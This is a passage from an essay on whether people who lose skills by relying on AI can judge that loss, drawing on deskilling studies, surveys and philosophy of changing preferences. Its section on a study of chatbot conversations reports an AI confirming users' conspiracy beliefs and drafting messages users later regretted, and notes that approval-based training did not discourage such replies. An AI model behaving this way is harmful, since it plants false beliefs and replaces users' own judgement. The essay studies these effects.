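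Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues, who found no decline in unaided detection over three years after AI arrived. But doctors can learn a lot in three years of practice, and that might hide a loss of skill. A lasting decline among experienced endoscopists looks less likely than it did when the Polish figures were the only evidence, though a temporary one remains quite plausible.

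### Learning to code and learning mathematics

The best experiments concern people learning something new. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

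Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without. The gap in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance. It was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one, and Shen and Tamkin think this difference is the reason.

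The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, complains that people treat the trial as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber. The trial doesn't show that AI slowed them down, since the AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be chance. Nor did anyone in the trial lose an ability. The AI group learnt less about one library, Trio, in under an hour, and took the quiz straight afterwards. They received a flat fee of $150 however they scored, so they had less reason to learn Trio than they would in a job that required it.

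Some participants learnt a lot while using the AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they worked. Twelve relied on the AI to write or debug their code, and the average scores for the different styles within this group ranged from 24% to 39%. Another twelve asked it to explain things, either as well as or instead of writing code, and the averages for their styles ranged from 65% to 86%, though the 86% comes from only two people. These averages are about as good as that of the programmers without AI, or better. But the participants chose how to work, and the stronger programmers may have been the ones who asked for explanations.

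The mathematics experiment is better evidence on this point because the researchers decided which kind of help each student got. Bastani and colleagues (2025) worked with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The students came from about fifty classrooms and had four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the term's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints rather than answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

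When Bastani and colleagues took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. They had relied too heavily on the chatbot during practice. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm. So the same underlying model can hinder learning or leave it roughly intact, depending on whether it gives students the answer.

The programmers who used AI were more aware than the students that they had learnt less. They rated their own learning lower than the programmers without AI did, and some said they had been "lazy" or still had many gaps in their understanding. But Shen and Tamkin asked them after the quiz, which had just shown them what they didn't know. Without the quiz they might have been quite satisfied, since both groups of programmers enjoyed the task. The students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learnt less or done worse than their classmates.

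Such effects are harder to see outside an experiment. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that newer cohorts of learners practise differently from older ones, in a way consistent with AI help. The change comes from who has joined, not from established users taking up AI. The paper's field data can't establish that AI caused the change, and it relies on Shen and Tamkin's trial for the causal link. That trial is limited support because it covered only 52 people and one library.

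### An accounting firm that switched its software off

The clearest case of people discovering that they had lost skills predates today's AI. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. In 2008 the firm gave its accountants a program that calculated depreciation on clients' buildings, vehicles and machines and produced the tax reports. The program followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, according to the technology site Stuff.

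In 2015 the firm decided to drop the program so that everyone would use the same system. Some months after the switch, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets didn't add up. The accountants had failed to record the differences between depreciation in the accounts and depreciation for tax. The old program had done this automatically, and one accountant admitted they hadn't known it had to be done. The firm had to call in the program's makers to fix the problem.

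Nobody worried while the program was running. An accountant with 15 years at the firm insisted that there had been no danger, because it worked. The team leader concluded that "the skills had eroded" only after the firm removed the program. Even then, the accountants asked for the automatic functions back, and Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the program highly beneficial and thought that complacency had caught his team off guard. So these people recognised the loss without concluding that using the program had been a mistake.

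This study is weak as a measurement of ability. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, some several times, but tested none of them. They also describe a mixture of lost skills and skills that people never acquired. Two of the accountants had joined around the time the firm introduced the program and had never mastered the finer points. The tax rules changed often, so even someone who remembered all the rules from 2008 would have been out of date. The one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules left soon after the firm decided to drop the program. But unlike the colonoscopy records, the interviews show what people thought about their abilities while those abilities were fading.

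### How quickly a lost skill comes back

An ability that someone could recover in a weekend is a much smaller loss than one that would take years. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, published a way of measuring this in 1885. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and then timed himself as he learnt the same lists again. The second time was quicker, and he expressed the difference as a share of the original effort, now known as savings:

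$$\text{savings} = \frac{T_{\text{first}} - T_{\text{again}}}{T_{\text{first}}}$$

After a month, relearning still took him about a fifth less time than the original learning had. If the letter writer needed 200 hours of practice to become good at letters and would need 50 to become good again, her savings would be 75%.

Savings, the faster relearning of a skill someone once had, can reveal differences between people that an ordinary test can't. Suppose a former translator and a beginner both score 40% on an unaided test today. After a month of practice, the former translator is back at 80%, a level the beginner takes two years to reach. The first test didn't show this difference because the former translator was out of practice. A single test soon after people lose access to the AI will therefore tend to make their loss of skill look more lasting than it is.

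If Pedersen and colleagues are right about the timing, the Polish endoscopists may be an example. Their detection rate might recover after a few weeks of unaided work, but a hospital that is happy with its AI has little reason to arrange that work. Similarly, the letter writer could relearn quickly but might never do so because she doesn't want to.

The accountants had no choice, and their experience was less encouraging than Ebbinghaus's. They reconstructed the old program's calculations from client files, read up on the law, and attended workshops and compulsory courses. In mid-2017, about two years after the firm's decision, their skills were clearly improving, but the team leader called the period "excruciating". Some of them were learning parts of the job for the first time, which would make relearning look slower than it was.

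None of these researchers compared the time people took to recover a skill with the time they first took to learn it. People relearning a skill are known to learn it faster the second time, but we can therefore only guess how far this applies to abilities lost through AI. If there is a threshold beyond which going back becomes disproportionately hard, as Margondai and colleagues propose, the heaviest users would save unusually little time when relearning a skill compared with first learning it.

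### What a sound test needs

If the letter writer kept copies of letters from before she used AI, they could serve as a baseline. An observer could ask her to write new letters without AI and have readers rate the old and new ones without knowing which are which. The letters should be for similar occasions, since a complaint to the gas company is easier to write than an apology to a brother. She also needs a reason to try. Letters from a friend who kept writing without AI over the same three years would help, because people's writing also changes for reasons unrelated to AI.

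She should predict how the readers will rate her before they see anything. If her prediction is much too high, she hasn't noticed the loss. The order matters because, as with the programmers, she may notice the loss only by taking the test.

The observer also has to make sure that she works without the AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the second, after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings.

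She should write several letters over a few weeks. The first will probably be rusty, and improvement from the first to the last would give some idea of how quickly the ability returns. Each unaided letter is also practice, so a long enough test would start to undo the loss it is meant to measure. Writing several letters also helps because any one may be good or bad by luck. The results for the six experienced Norwegian endoscopists show how much luck matters. The figures are the share of colonoscopies in which each doctor found a polyp of 5 millimetres or more, with the number of colonoscopies in brackets.

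| Doctor | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36.1% (216) | 34.3% (213) | 28.5% (260) |
| B | 37.3% (83) | 35.0% (103) | 38.3% (107) |
| C | 11.6% (95) | 13.0% (100) | 9.4% (117) |
| D | 28.6% (325) | 20.5% (312) | 25.1% (255) |
| E | 14.3% (91) | 22.0% (100) | 27.7% (47) |
| F | 29.4% (265) | 31.9% (260) | 31.3% (259) |

Pedersen and colleagues count three of these six doctors as deskilled and three as improved, though the group's average hardly moved. An average near zero could hide real losses in some people and real gains in others, or the individual changes could all be noise. Chance alone would produce a change as large as Doctor A's fall of nearly eight points about one time in thirteen, so it wouldn't be surprising to see one among six doctors.

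To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one in a single doctor, a hospital would need roughly 800 unaided colonoscopies from before the AI and another 800 from after. At the rate in the Polish records, the first set would take nearly five years to collect and the second nearly six, with the doctor practising unaided throughout. Showing every doctor the same recorded colonoscopies, with and without adenomas, would probably require far fewer, because the patients would no longer differ between the two tests.

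## Reading and testing the absence of regret

A test can show the letter writer how much worse she has become at writing letters, but not how much weight her contentment deserves as evidence. Sen met the same difficulty with people's reports of illness. *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949) covered the health of people in Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows reported far less ill health than widowers did. Sen doubted that the widows were healthier, since widows in rural India were often badly deprived. He thought they had come to regard poor health as normal.

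The gap alone doesn't prove him right. Girls in Bengal often married much older men, so more of the widows may have been young, and young people are ill less often. Women may also have been less willing to complain to a stranger. To choose between these explanations, somebody would have had to examine the widows or find out how long they lived.

Comparisons between Indian states offer that kind of check. In later surveys, people in Kerala reported more illness than the national average, while people in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh reported far less. Yet people in Kerala live longer, so the low figures from Bihar can hardly mean that its people are healthier. Death rates help because they don't depend on what people have come to regard as normal.

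The letter writer's "I don't mind" depends on both what has happened to her and the standard she judges it by. A doctor can judge a widow's illness by a separate standard, but letter writing has no measure comparable to a death rate. The evidence has to come from less direct sources, such as what people say just after relying on an AI, what they do when someone takes it away, and whether their answers change when their situation does.

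### Regret in 1.5 million conversations

The largest collection of such evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations that users had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025. AI models read the conversations so that no researcher saw any particular person's. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a second rated the rest on scales from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one step of a human's.

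The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Someone with GPS who can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered by that loss. The letter writer is a harder case, because she may need her skill to tell her brother what she really means.

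A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, an AI that confirms a user's theory about a government plot creates severe potential for false belief. They found severe potential for false belief in about one conversation in 1,300. Anthropic gives figures of one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of conversations about software.

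They also looked for signs that the potential had become real, and found them for false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and for actions in 0.018% (about 270). They found none for value judgements.

Users reacted very differently in two clusters of similar conversations, each with about 50 cases. In one, users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies, or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of these beliefs, and most went on believing. In the other, users had sent messages to people they were dating, former partners and relatives after Claude drafted the messages or coached the users on what to write. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

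These last users had done much the same as the letter writer, but they minded. One likely reason is that their messages often went badly. The recipient blocked them or turned them down, or the quarrel got worse, which gave them a specific event to regret. Users whose messages were well received had no such event, even if the words were no more their own. The letter writer probably has none either, since the brother always replies.

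Regret was one of the main signs by which the researchers recognised these cases, so they would have missed most senders who felt none. The findings therefore don't show that people who send AI-written messages usually regret it. Suppose that 1,000 people send messages that conflict with their values, 300 of them come to realise it, and a fifth of those 300 return to the same conversation and say so. The method finds 60 cases. If people get used to the AI's way of putting things, so that only 30 of the 1,000 realise it and the same share say so, the method finds six cases, 90% fewer, even though just as many people sent messages that conflict with their values.

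Sharma and colleagues accept that their figures are probably a lower bound, and that people can lose themselves in something for years before they recognise it. They also examined each conversation separately. If a user sent the message on Monday and expressed regret in a new conversation on Tuesday, the researchers could not connect the two.

The method works better for false beliefs. The model could assess how likely it was that a user's dead relative was stalking them, and could note what the user did next, so it found cases that the users themselves didn't recognise. The likelihood of the belief gave a check independent of the user's own view, as death rates do in the comparison of Kerala and Bihar. The model had no such check on whether a message to a user's sister expressed the user's values. It depended on the user's own judgement, and if that judgement has faded along with the ability,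 the transcript contains no evidence of the loss.

### What the approval ratings mean

Claude's users can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues compared the share of positive ratings across categories in more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it had a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when there were signs that someone had actually made a value judgement or taken an action that wasn't their own.

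The low ratings come from the feedback sample, whereas the researchers found no actual cases of distorted value judgements in the December sample. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference. Finding no cases in 1.5 million conversations suggests a rate below about one in 500,000. At that rate the feedback sample would contain about one case, too few to draw conclusions about ratings. Detectable cases must therefore have been more common among the rated conversations.

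People tend to rate conversations that went unusually well or unusually badly, and users angry enough to tell the chatbot they resent its advice are also likely to press the thumbs-down button. The feedback sample also covers a whole year and includes older versions of Claude. So the two findings are compatible, but we can learn little from the low ratings about how people feel when their judgement has been distorted, because the regret that identifies a case also lowers its rating.

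The high ratings for potential disempowerment are more informative, because the classification didn't depend on whether the user was pleased. They still don't show that people enjoy having their judgement replaced. A woman who asks whether her husband is manipulating her, and gets a firm yes, may be glad of a clear answer. Nobody knows how she would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have a robust desire to defer, in which case the ratings would reflect what those people want.

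The ratings matter outside research because AI companies train their systems partly on human approval. A common method uses a preference model, which learns to predict the responses people will prefer and then scores the assistant's responses during training. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model would discourage disempowering replies. They generated 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering reply. Then they collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had a preference model pick the best from larger and larger sets. As the sets grew, the share of disempowering replies among the replies it picked hardly rose or fell, whereas it would have fallen if the model had scored such replies lower than the others.

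The prompts were deliberately unusual, and the AI that graded the replies was inconsistent, which may have hidden a real effect. Even so, the result gives no reason to expect that training on approval will remove this kind of help. A company that treats high satisfaction as proof that its users are doing well relies on the short argument from no regret to no harm, except that it starts from users' approval instead of their lack of regret.

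### Developers who would not work without AI

People's behaviour when they have to manage without an AI might reveal more than what they say to it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, came across some evidence of this by accident. It had earlier found that AI made experienced open-source developers about 19% slower. In August 2025 it began a new experiment, eventually covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

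More developers than before declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR's raw estimates were that AI cut the time taken by 18% for developers from the first study and by 4% for new ones, but both were compatible with no effect. METR concluded that so many developers and tasks were missing that the data were unreliable.

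These developers plainly preferred having AI, and there are at least three explanations for how strongly they preferred it.

The simplest explanation is that the AI had become very useful. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 alone. METR thinks that such higher expectations of AI were the main cause. These expectations could be wrong, since METR had already found that developers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable.

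The pay had also fallen, from $150 an hour to $50. Because METR paid by the hour, the developer with the 20-hour tasks would have earned $900 for the extra 18 hours. If he still preferred to avoid them, avoiding an hour of unaided work must have been worth more than $50 to him, because the work was tedious or because he had other things he could do. He might have agreed to do the tasks unaided for $150 an hour. METR could find out how much the pay mattered by offering the old rate to some developers at random.

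The remaining explanation is that unaided work had become harder for them than it used to be. One developer compared it to walking across a city after becoming "more used to taking an Uber". That could describe a loss of ability or only a growing dislike of working unaided. METR's experiment compared work with AI to work without it, so its results can't distinguish between the two. Ten of the developers had done unaided tasks in both studies, but their earlier and later results may not be comparable, because they chose the tasks themselves and some may have held back the ones they dreaded.

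All three explanations could be true of the same developer. The translator whose tastes never changed also grew keener to delegate every year, partly because her own skill was shrinking. People become less willing to do without a tool when the tool improves or when their own skill declines, so we can't tell from a refusal to work without it which of the two has changed.

The refusals do create a problem for testing people without AI. If the people who have lost the most are also the least willing to take the test, the results will underestimate the average loss. An employer could require everyone to take part, but a researcher relying on volunteers would have to pay them more or ask for less of their time. For this reason, METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay.

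### People who rely on AI and worry about it

Plenty of heavy users still care what they can do by themselves, though the developers might give the opposite impression. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in a recent survey of US health-care workers were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

Worry differs from regret because it concerns what may happen and requires no past mistake. A physician can worry about her skills without having lost any, or while still thinking that using the AI is right. But someone who worries about losing a skill still thinks it worth having, so if she does lose it, she could at first notice the loss and mind it.

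In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, 74 of the 290 young adults called themselves dependent on AI chatbots. They typically used one several times a day, and the others several times a week. Yet on average the 74 disagreed with the statements that existing questionnaires use to detect dependence. Few of them thought, for example, that they couldn't bear to lose access. A researcher using only those questionnaires would have classed most of them as not dependent, even though they had described the problem in their own words. One said that AI had improved their grades but that they had learnt less because it did their schoolwork. Another knew that the information wouldn't help later on and used the chatbot to get the work over with.

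These young adults could see what they were giving up and gave it up anyway. The self-described dependent users were also more excited about AI than the others and more eager to use it in their jobs. Enthusiasm for a tool is therefore poor evidence that its user has noticed no cost.

A survey of software practitioners had the opposite pattern. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 practitioners in 17 countries about large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Ten questions drew on addiction research, and for most of these, more than half the participants answered "often" or "very often". Many said, for example, that they had planned to rely less on these tools and failed to follow through.

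Their own descriptions were much calmer. When asked to imagine arriving at work without the tools, 45 expected to be slower or need more effort, and 35 expected little or no effect. Only a few mentioned an emotional reaction. One participant said it would not make much difference because "I would wait until the LLM was available again". This person would stop working until the AI came back, though a quick reader might think they could do without it.

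de Souza Santos and colleagues warn that their figures don't estimate how common any of this is among software engineers. They wrote the questions themselves and didn't validate them statistically, and people's guesses about a day without AI may be wrong. The numbers are still useful for another purpose. The young adults sounded more dependent in their own words than in their ticked boxes, and the engineers sounded less so. If the form of the question makes this much difference, one calm answer to one question is very weak evidence that a person has no regrets.

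An observer should therefore ask the letter writer several questions, including one about her past choice, such as "If you could start these three years again, would you do the same?"

The surveys also count against the idea that heavy use normally leads to preference inversion. An engineer who keeps planning to rely less on AI, and keeps failing, does not have inverted preferences, because they still want to rely on it less. But surveys are bad at counting people who have lost both the ability to work without AI and the wish to do so, because they would answer "never" when asked how often they try to cut back, just as people who have lost nothing would.

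### Four tests

To learn more, an observer has to change something about the person's situation and see whether the person's answer changes. The four possible reasons for the letter writer's lack of regret would lead to different results.

| Why she feels no regret | When she learns the size of her loss | After a month without the AI | After she regains the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hasn't noticed the loss | She may change her answer | She notices it for herself | She may keep writing |
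| Losing the skill led her to stop valuing it | No change | She wants the AI back | She values writing again |
| Going back would cost too much | She already knew, and may say she wishes she had kept it up | She wants the AI back | She keeps writing |
| She is better off | No change | She wants the AI back | She goes back to the AI |

The second and last rows differ only in the final column, so neither information nor a month without the AI would distinguish a woman who has dismissed the skill because she can't have it from one who is right to do without it. The predictions are also only tendencies, because each test can change the person in ways unrelated to her reasons.

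#### Recording standards in advance

Before people start to rely on an AI, or as soon afterwards as possible, they can write down what they think good work looks like, which abilities they would mind losing, and what they would accept in exchange. Years later, they can compare their views with that record. Memory is a poor substitute because people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

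An employer could do this at little expense. The accounting firm that installed its depreciation program in 2008 could have asked its accountants which calculations they wanted to be able to do by hand in five years. If they had said "all of them", the managers would have had a reason to schedule some practice. It is too late for the letter writer to do this properly, but her old emails may help. If she told a friend four years ago that sending a shop-bought sympathy card was worse than sending nothing, and she now sends condolences that she hasn't read through, her standard has changed.

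The record shows that she has changed, but not whether she was right to. She wrote to her friend before she knew how good an AI's letters could be, much as people are often confident about how they will raise children before they have any. The record can also influence her later answer, because someone who wrote that she would hate to lose her skill may say she hates having lost it to avoid contradicting herself.

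#### Showing people what they have lost

If the letter writer has taken an unaided test, an observer can tell her the result and ask her again about the past three years. If her answer changes, that suggests her contentment depended on not knowing the result. If her answer stays the same, either the loss doesn't matter to her or she can no longer see what is missing.

The observer can try to separate these by asking her to rank unsigned letters, including some she wrote before she had the AI, some she wrote recently without it, and some the AI wrote. People who have received condolences or apologies rank the same letters. If her ranking is close to theirs, she can still tell a good letter from a smooth one, and her indifference deserves more weight. If she ranks the smoothest letters first and the other readers rank them last, her standard has probably declined.

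She might recognise her own letters and judge them too kindly or too harshly. The readers may also have changed, since they receive more AI-written letters every year. Almost anyone who learns that their ability has fallen by 15% will be upset for a day or two, whether or not the ability matters to their life, so the observer should ask again a month later.

#### Taking the AI away for a while

The best model for this test is an experiment on social media. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Compared with users who kept their accounts, these users spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views, and reported somewhat higher well-being.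 Afterwards, they used Facebook less than the comparison group did and valued it less.

Before the experiment, the participants used Facebook every day and wanted a good deal of money to give it up, which suggested that it was worth a lot to them. After a month away, it seemed to be worth less. Their earlier choices had partly reflected habit, or a mistaken idea of what life without Facebook would be like.

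A researcher could do the same with AI by asking a randomly chosen half of a group of users to go without it for a month. Before and after that month, everyone would say how much they would have to be paid to give it up for another month. If the amount fell among those who had gone without AI, their earlier attachment would look less like a settled judgement.

But unlike someone who quits Facebook, the letter writer needs a skill to manage without her AI. She would spend the month slowly writing bad letters to people who expect good ones quickly, and would probably want more money to do it again. The table predicts this for three of the four reasons, so we would learn very little from her wanting the AI back. Being glad to be rid of it would be much stronger evidence, because nearly everything about the month would have pushed her towards wanting it back. A longer withdrawal would be a fairer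 test, but at some point it would become retraining.

Relying on volunteers is a problem here too. Allcott and colleagues could study the effects of leaving Facebook only on people willing to leave for the payment offered, and METR's experience suggests that the keenest users of AI would decline to join such a study.

#### Restoring the skill and asking again

In the last test, the letter writer practises until readers rate her letters as highly as the ones she wrote before she had the AI. She then chooses between writing and delegating, with both options as open to her as anyone can make them. If she goes back to the AI, losing the skill can't be the reason she prefers it, because she has the skill again.

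If she keeps writing, the result is harder to interpret, because her preferences have adapted to the retraining too. People who have spent 50 hours on something like to think it was worth the work. Her new fondness for writing might also come from a teacher's attention and the pleasure of getting better at something, both of which a course in watercolours would have given her.

The two possible results therefore differ in strength as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the observer starts with a 30% chance that reliance has harmed her. After retraining, 80% of harmed people would keep writing, and so would 40% of unharmed people, because they have just put so much effort into it. If she keeps writing, the chance of harm rises to 46%. If she goes back to the AI, it falls to 12.5%. When retraining is more persuasive, keeping on writing is even weaker evidence of harm. If 90% of harmed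 people and 80% of unharmed people would keep writing, her doing so raises the chance only to about 33%, while going back to the AI still lowers it to about 18%.

A researcher can reduce the problem without removing it. Half the participants could relearn the lost skill while the other half take an equally demanding course in something else, which would show how much of the change comes from taking any course. The researcher could also wait six months before asking, so that the initial enthusiasm fades, and look at what people do rather than what they say. But by then participants will have started to lose the skill again unless they kept practising, which would have given them six more months to get attached to it.

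Retraining also takes a lot of time. It makes little sense to put someone through 50 hours of practice to find out whether she should mind about six letters a year. A few well-chosen questions and an afternoon of ranking letters are enough for her. A hospital with 200 endoscopists has more at stake and can spread the effort across more people, so it could reasonably retrain a random sample of them and ask whether they would have wanted to keep the skill.

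Even perfect tests can end in a disagreement. Suppose the letter writer knew exactly what she had lost and was content to delegate, but after retraining is appalled that she ever did. The tests have then ruled out ignorance on both occasions, and no further test could settle which of her two judgements should prevail.

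## Choosing between the earlier and the later judgement

Three years ago, the letter writer would have been dismayed to learn that an AI would write to her brother, but today she would say that this is nothing to fuss about. Each judgement is right by the standard she holds when she makes it. An observer can't settle the matter by asking her to choose between them, because she would choose by whatever standard she holds when asked.

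The translator's case gives a numerical example of the disagreement. When her tastes never changed, five delegated years were worth 43.5 to her, compared with 50 for staying in practice. But if she comes to enjoy correcting the AI's drafts after three delegated years, and finds translating from scratch tedious, each later delegated year is worth 11 to her and each unaided year only 3, whatever her skill. Her tastes would not have changed if she had stayed in practice.

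| Tastes used to judge the five years | Delegating | Staying in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Her original tastes | 43.5 | 50 |
| Her changed tastes | 55 | 15 |
| The tastes she holds in each year | 51.1 | 50 |

The 51.1 consists of three delegated years at their old values, 29.1 in all, and two more at 11 each.

Anyone who judges by a person's original tastes assumes that her later tastes carry no authority. That is reasonable if something went wrong in the way her tastes changed, but as a general rule it would require adults to live by what they wanted as children.

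Judging by her changed tastes assumes that her later judgement is better than her earlier one. One reason to think so is that she has now tried both ways of working, while she had tried only one when she started. But the same assumption would justify any practice that eventually makes people like it.

Judging each year by the tastes she holds in it assumes that a year goes well if it suits the person living through it. This counts a change of taste as a gain whenever the new tastes are easier to satisfy, even though it seems fair to both her earlier and later selves. It also assumes that 11 points under the new tastes are worth as much as 11 under the old. If a new point were worth only half an old one, she would still prefer delegating by the same ratio, 5.5 to 1.5, but the total for delegation would fall to 40.1, well below 50. Even a 5% discount would reverse the result. The right exchange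 rate can't be worked out from her choices, because they only show how she compares the options at the time.

### Wishes that a person no longer has

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked whether people have any reason to do what they used to want to do. Between the ages of 7 and 24 he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He did stop, but not because he had decided that poetry mattered less. If the old desire still counted, he would have a strong reason to write poems he no longer wants to write. He thinks most of us would find this hard to believe.

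Parfit was arguing against the view that a rational person tries to fulfil all the desires they have over their whole life. Someone who holds this view can insist that seventeen years of wanting to be a poet still count. If they instead let people ignore past desires, they have to explain why people must give full weight to future desires, which people don't have now either.

Parfit takes an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a young man who loves risk and spontaneity expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit says that if the man now thinks those future values worthless, it would be irrational to give them the same weight as his present ones. On this argument, the letter writer can ignore what she used to want, but three years ago she could also have ignored her future contentment. If a friend had told her then not to worry about losing the skill because she wouldn't miss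 it, she could have replied that she cared about it now, and that her future indifference was no reason to stop caring.

People want some things only on the condition that they still want them when the time comes. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want to only if they still feel like it then. But someone who has paid for fifty years into a fund to save Venice may want the city saved even if they later stop caring. The letter writer's old wish to write her letters herself could have been of either kind. If she wrote because she enjoyed it, the wish ended when the enjoyment did. If she thought that grieving friends deserved her own words, her loss of interest doesn't obviously cancel it. People who record their standards before relying on an AI should therefore also record whether they would want to keep each ability even if they stopped caring about it.

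How she lost the wish also matters. Parfit thinks that people can rationally ignore a desire that depended on a value judgement they have since rejected, unless the change of mind was a corruption. He remarks that many poets choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their *Selected Poems*. Someone who expects to decline like this should give more weight to what they used to value. But Parfit points out that such a person still believes what they used to believe, even if they care less. If the letter writer's ear for a good sentence has faded without her noticing, she has no suspicion of decline to act on.

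Philosophers dispute these arguments about what people have reason to do. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts Parfit's case for ignoring desires that we no longer care about. Whether people benefit from getting what they once wanted is a separate question, and *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* treats the answer as unclear when they no longer want it by the time they get it.

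### Being glad afterwards

People often make a hard choice by asking which option they will be glad to have taken. Harman (2009) examines when this works in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. She uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, whether or not one feels happy about it.

The reasoning works well when Harman has to choose between writing a paper and going to the cinema. But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can reason in the same way. She will love the child, and it will then be reasonable for her not to wish the child away. Having the baby now is still a bad idea, because her life would go much better if she waited and there is not yet any child for her to love.

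Harman rejects the tempting principle that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you will be in no worse a position to judge, you should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, but what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love and what sort of person you have become.

Harman's example of joining the Army Reserves is closer to reliance on AI, since it involves a change of character rather than love for a child. She doesn't mind being a bit lazy and likes her tendency to challenge authority. If she joined, she would become tough and respectful and would come to value those traits. She thinks this foreseeable approval gives her no good reason to join. One objection is that the principle she rejects might fail only in cases of love. She replies that once we know a general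 principle is false, we have no reason to trust the rest of it. Her reply is a little hasty, since a principle can hold outside its exceptions, but a new character does seem to raise the same difficulty as a new attachment.

Elster and Colburn look for a fault in the later preference, but Harman doesn't need to find one. She mentions Elizabeth Barnes's criticism of the idea that deaf people are glad to be deaf only because their preferences have adapted. Harman agrees that their gladness can be entirely reasonable, although she makes the controversial claim that it would have been better for them to hear. In the same way, an observer can think the translator should have stayed in practice without telling her she is wrong to be glad now.

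Harman still regards gladness as good evidence in ordinary cases, but not when it is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from love for someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. At least two of these exceptions could apply to the letter writer. She may be glad because she can't see what the AI's letters lack, or because she can't picture herself as a woman who spends an evening on a condolence letter.

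The strength of the feeling doesn't help much in choosing between the two judgements. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and only just copes. If Mary has a fifth, she will be much gladder of it than she would have been of stopping at four, even though the whole family will be worse off. Similarly, if the translator delegates, she ends up preferring delegation by 40 points, but if she stays in practice, she prefers that by only 6.5. The larger gap shows how far her tastes have moved.

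Pettigrew (2018) argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that the reasoning is always mistaken because it compares the wrong things. He imagines a cafeteria with two menus. On the first, he takes a pill that makes him love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then he gets the sorbet. On the second, he takes a pill that makes him hate the sorbet, and hate the ice cream slightly less, and then he gets the ice cream. With either pill he would rather have the ice cream, so only the second menu leaves him glad of what he got. The first menu is obviously better, because he ends up eating something he loves.

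The translator makes the same mistake if she compares 55 with 15. She rates a life of unaided work at 15 only because of tastes she would never have acquired in that life. If she had lived it, she would have rated it at 50, so delegation is ahead by 5 points rather than the 40 she sees.

R. Jay Wallace's *The View from Here* (2013) explains why such people may be unable to regret what they did. He argues that someone who is unreservedly glad of a person or project at the centre of their life can't consistently wish away whatever made it possible, even a bad decision or an injustice. Their gladness doesn't make the decision right. Suppose the letter writer met her husband on an evening when she would otherwise have been writing. On Wallace's view, she can't on balance regret delegating that night's letters, though it may still have been a mistake to hand them all over. This will explain only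 a few cases of reliance on AI. Most users would have had the same families and friends without it, so nothing they love depends on their having lost the skill.

### Choices that change the chooser

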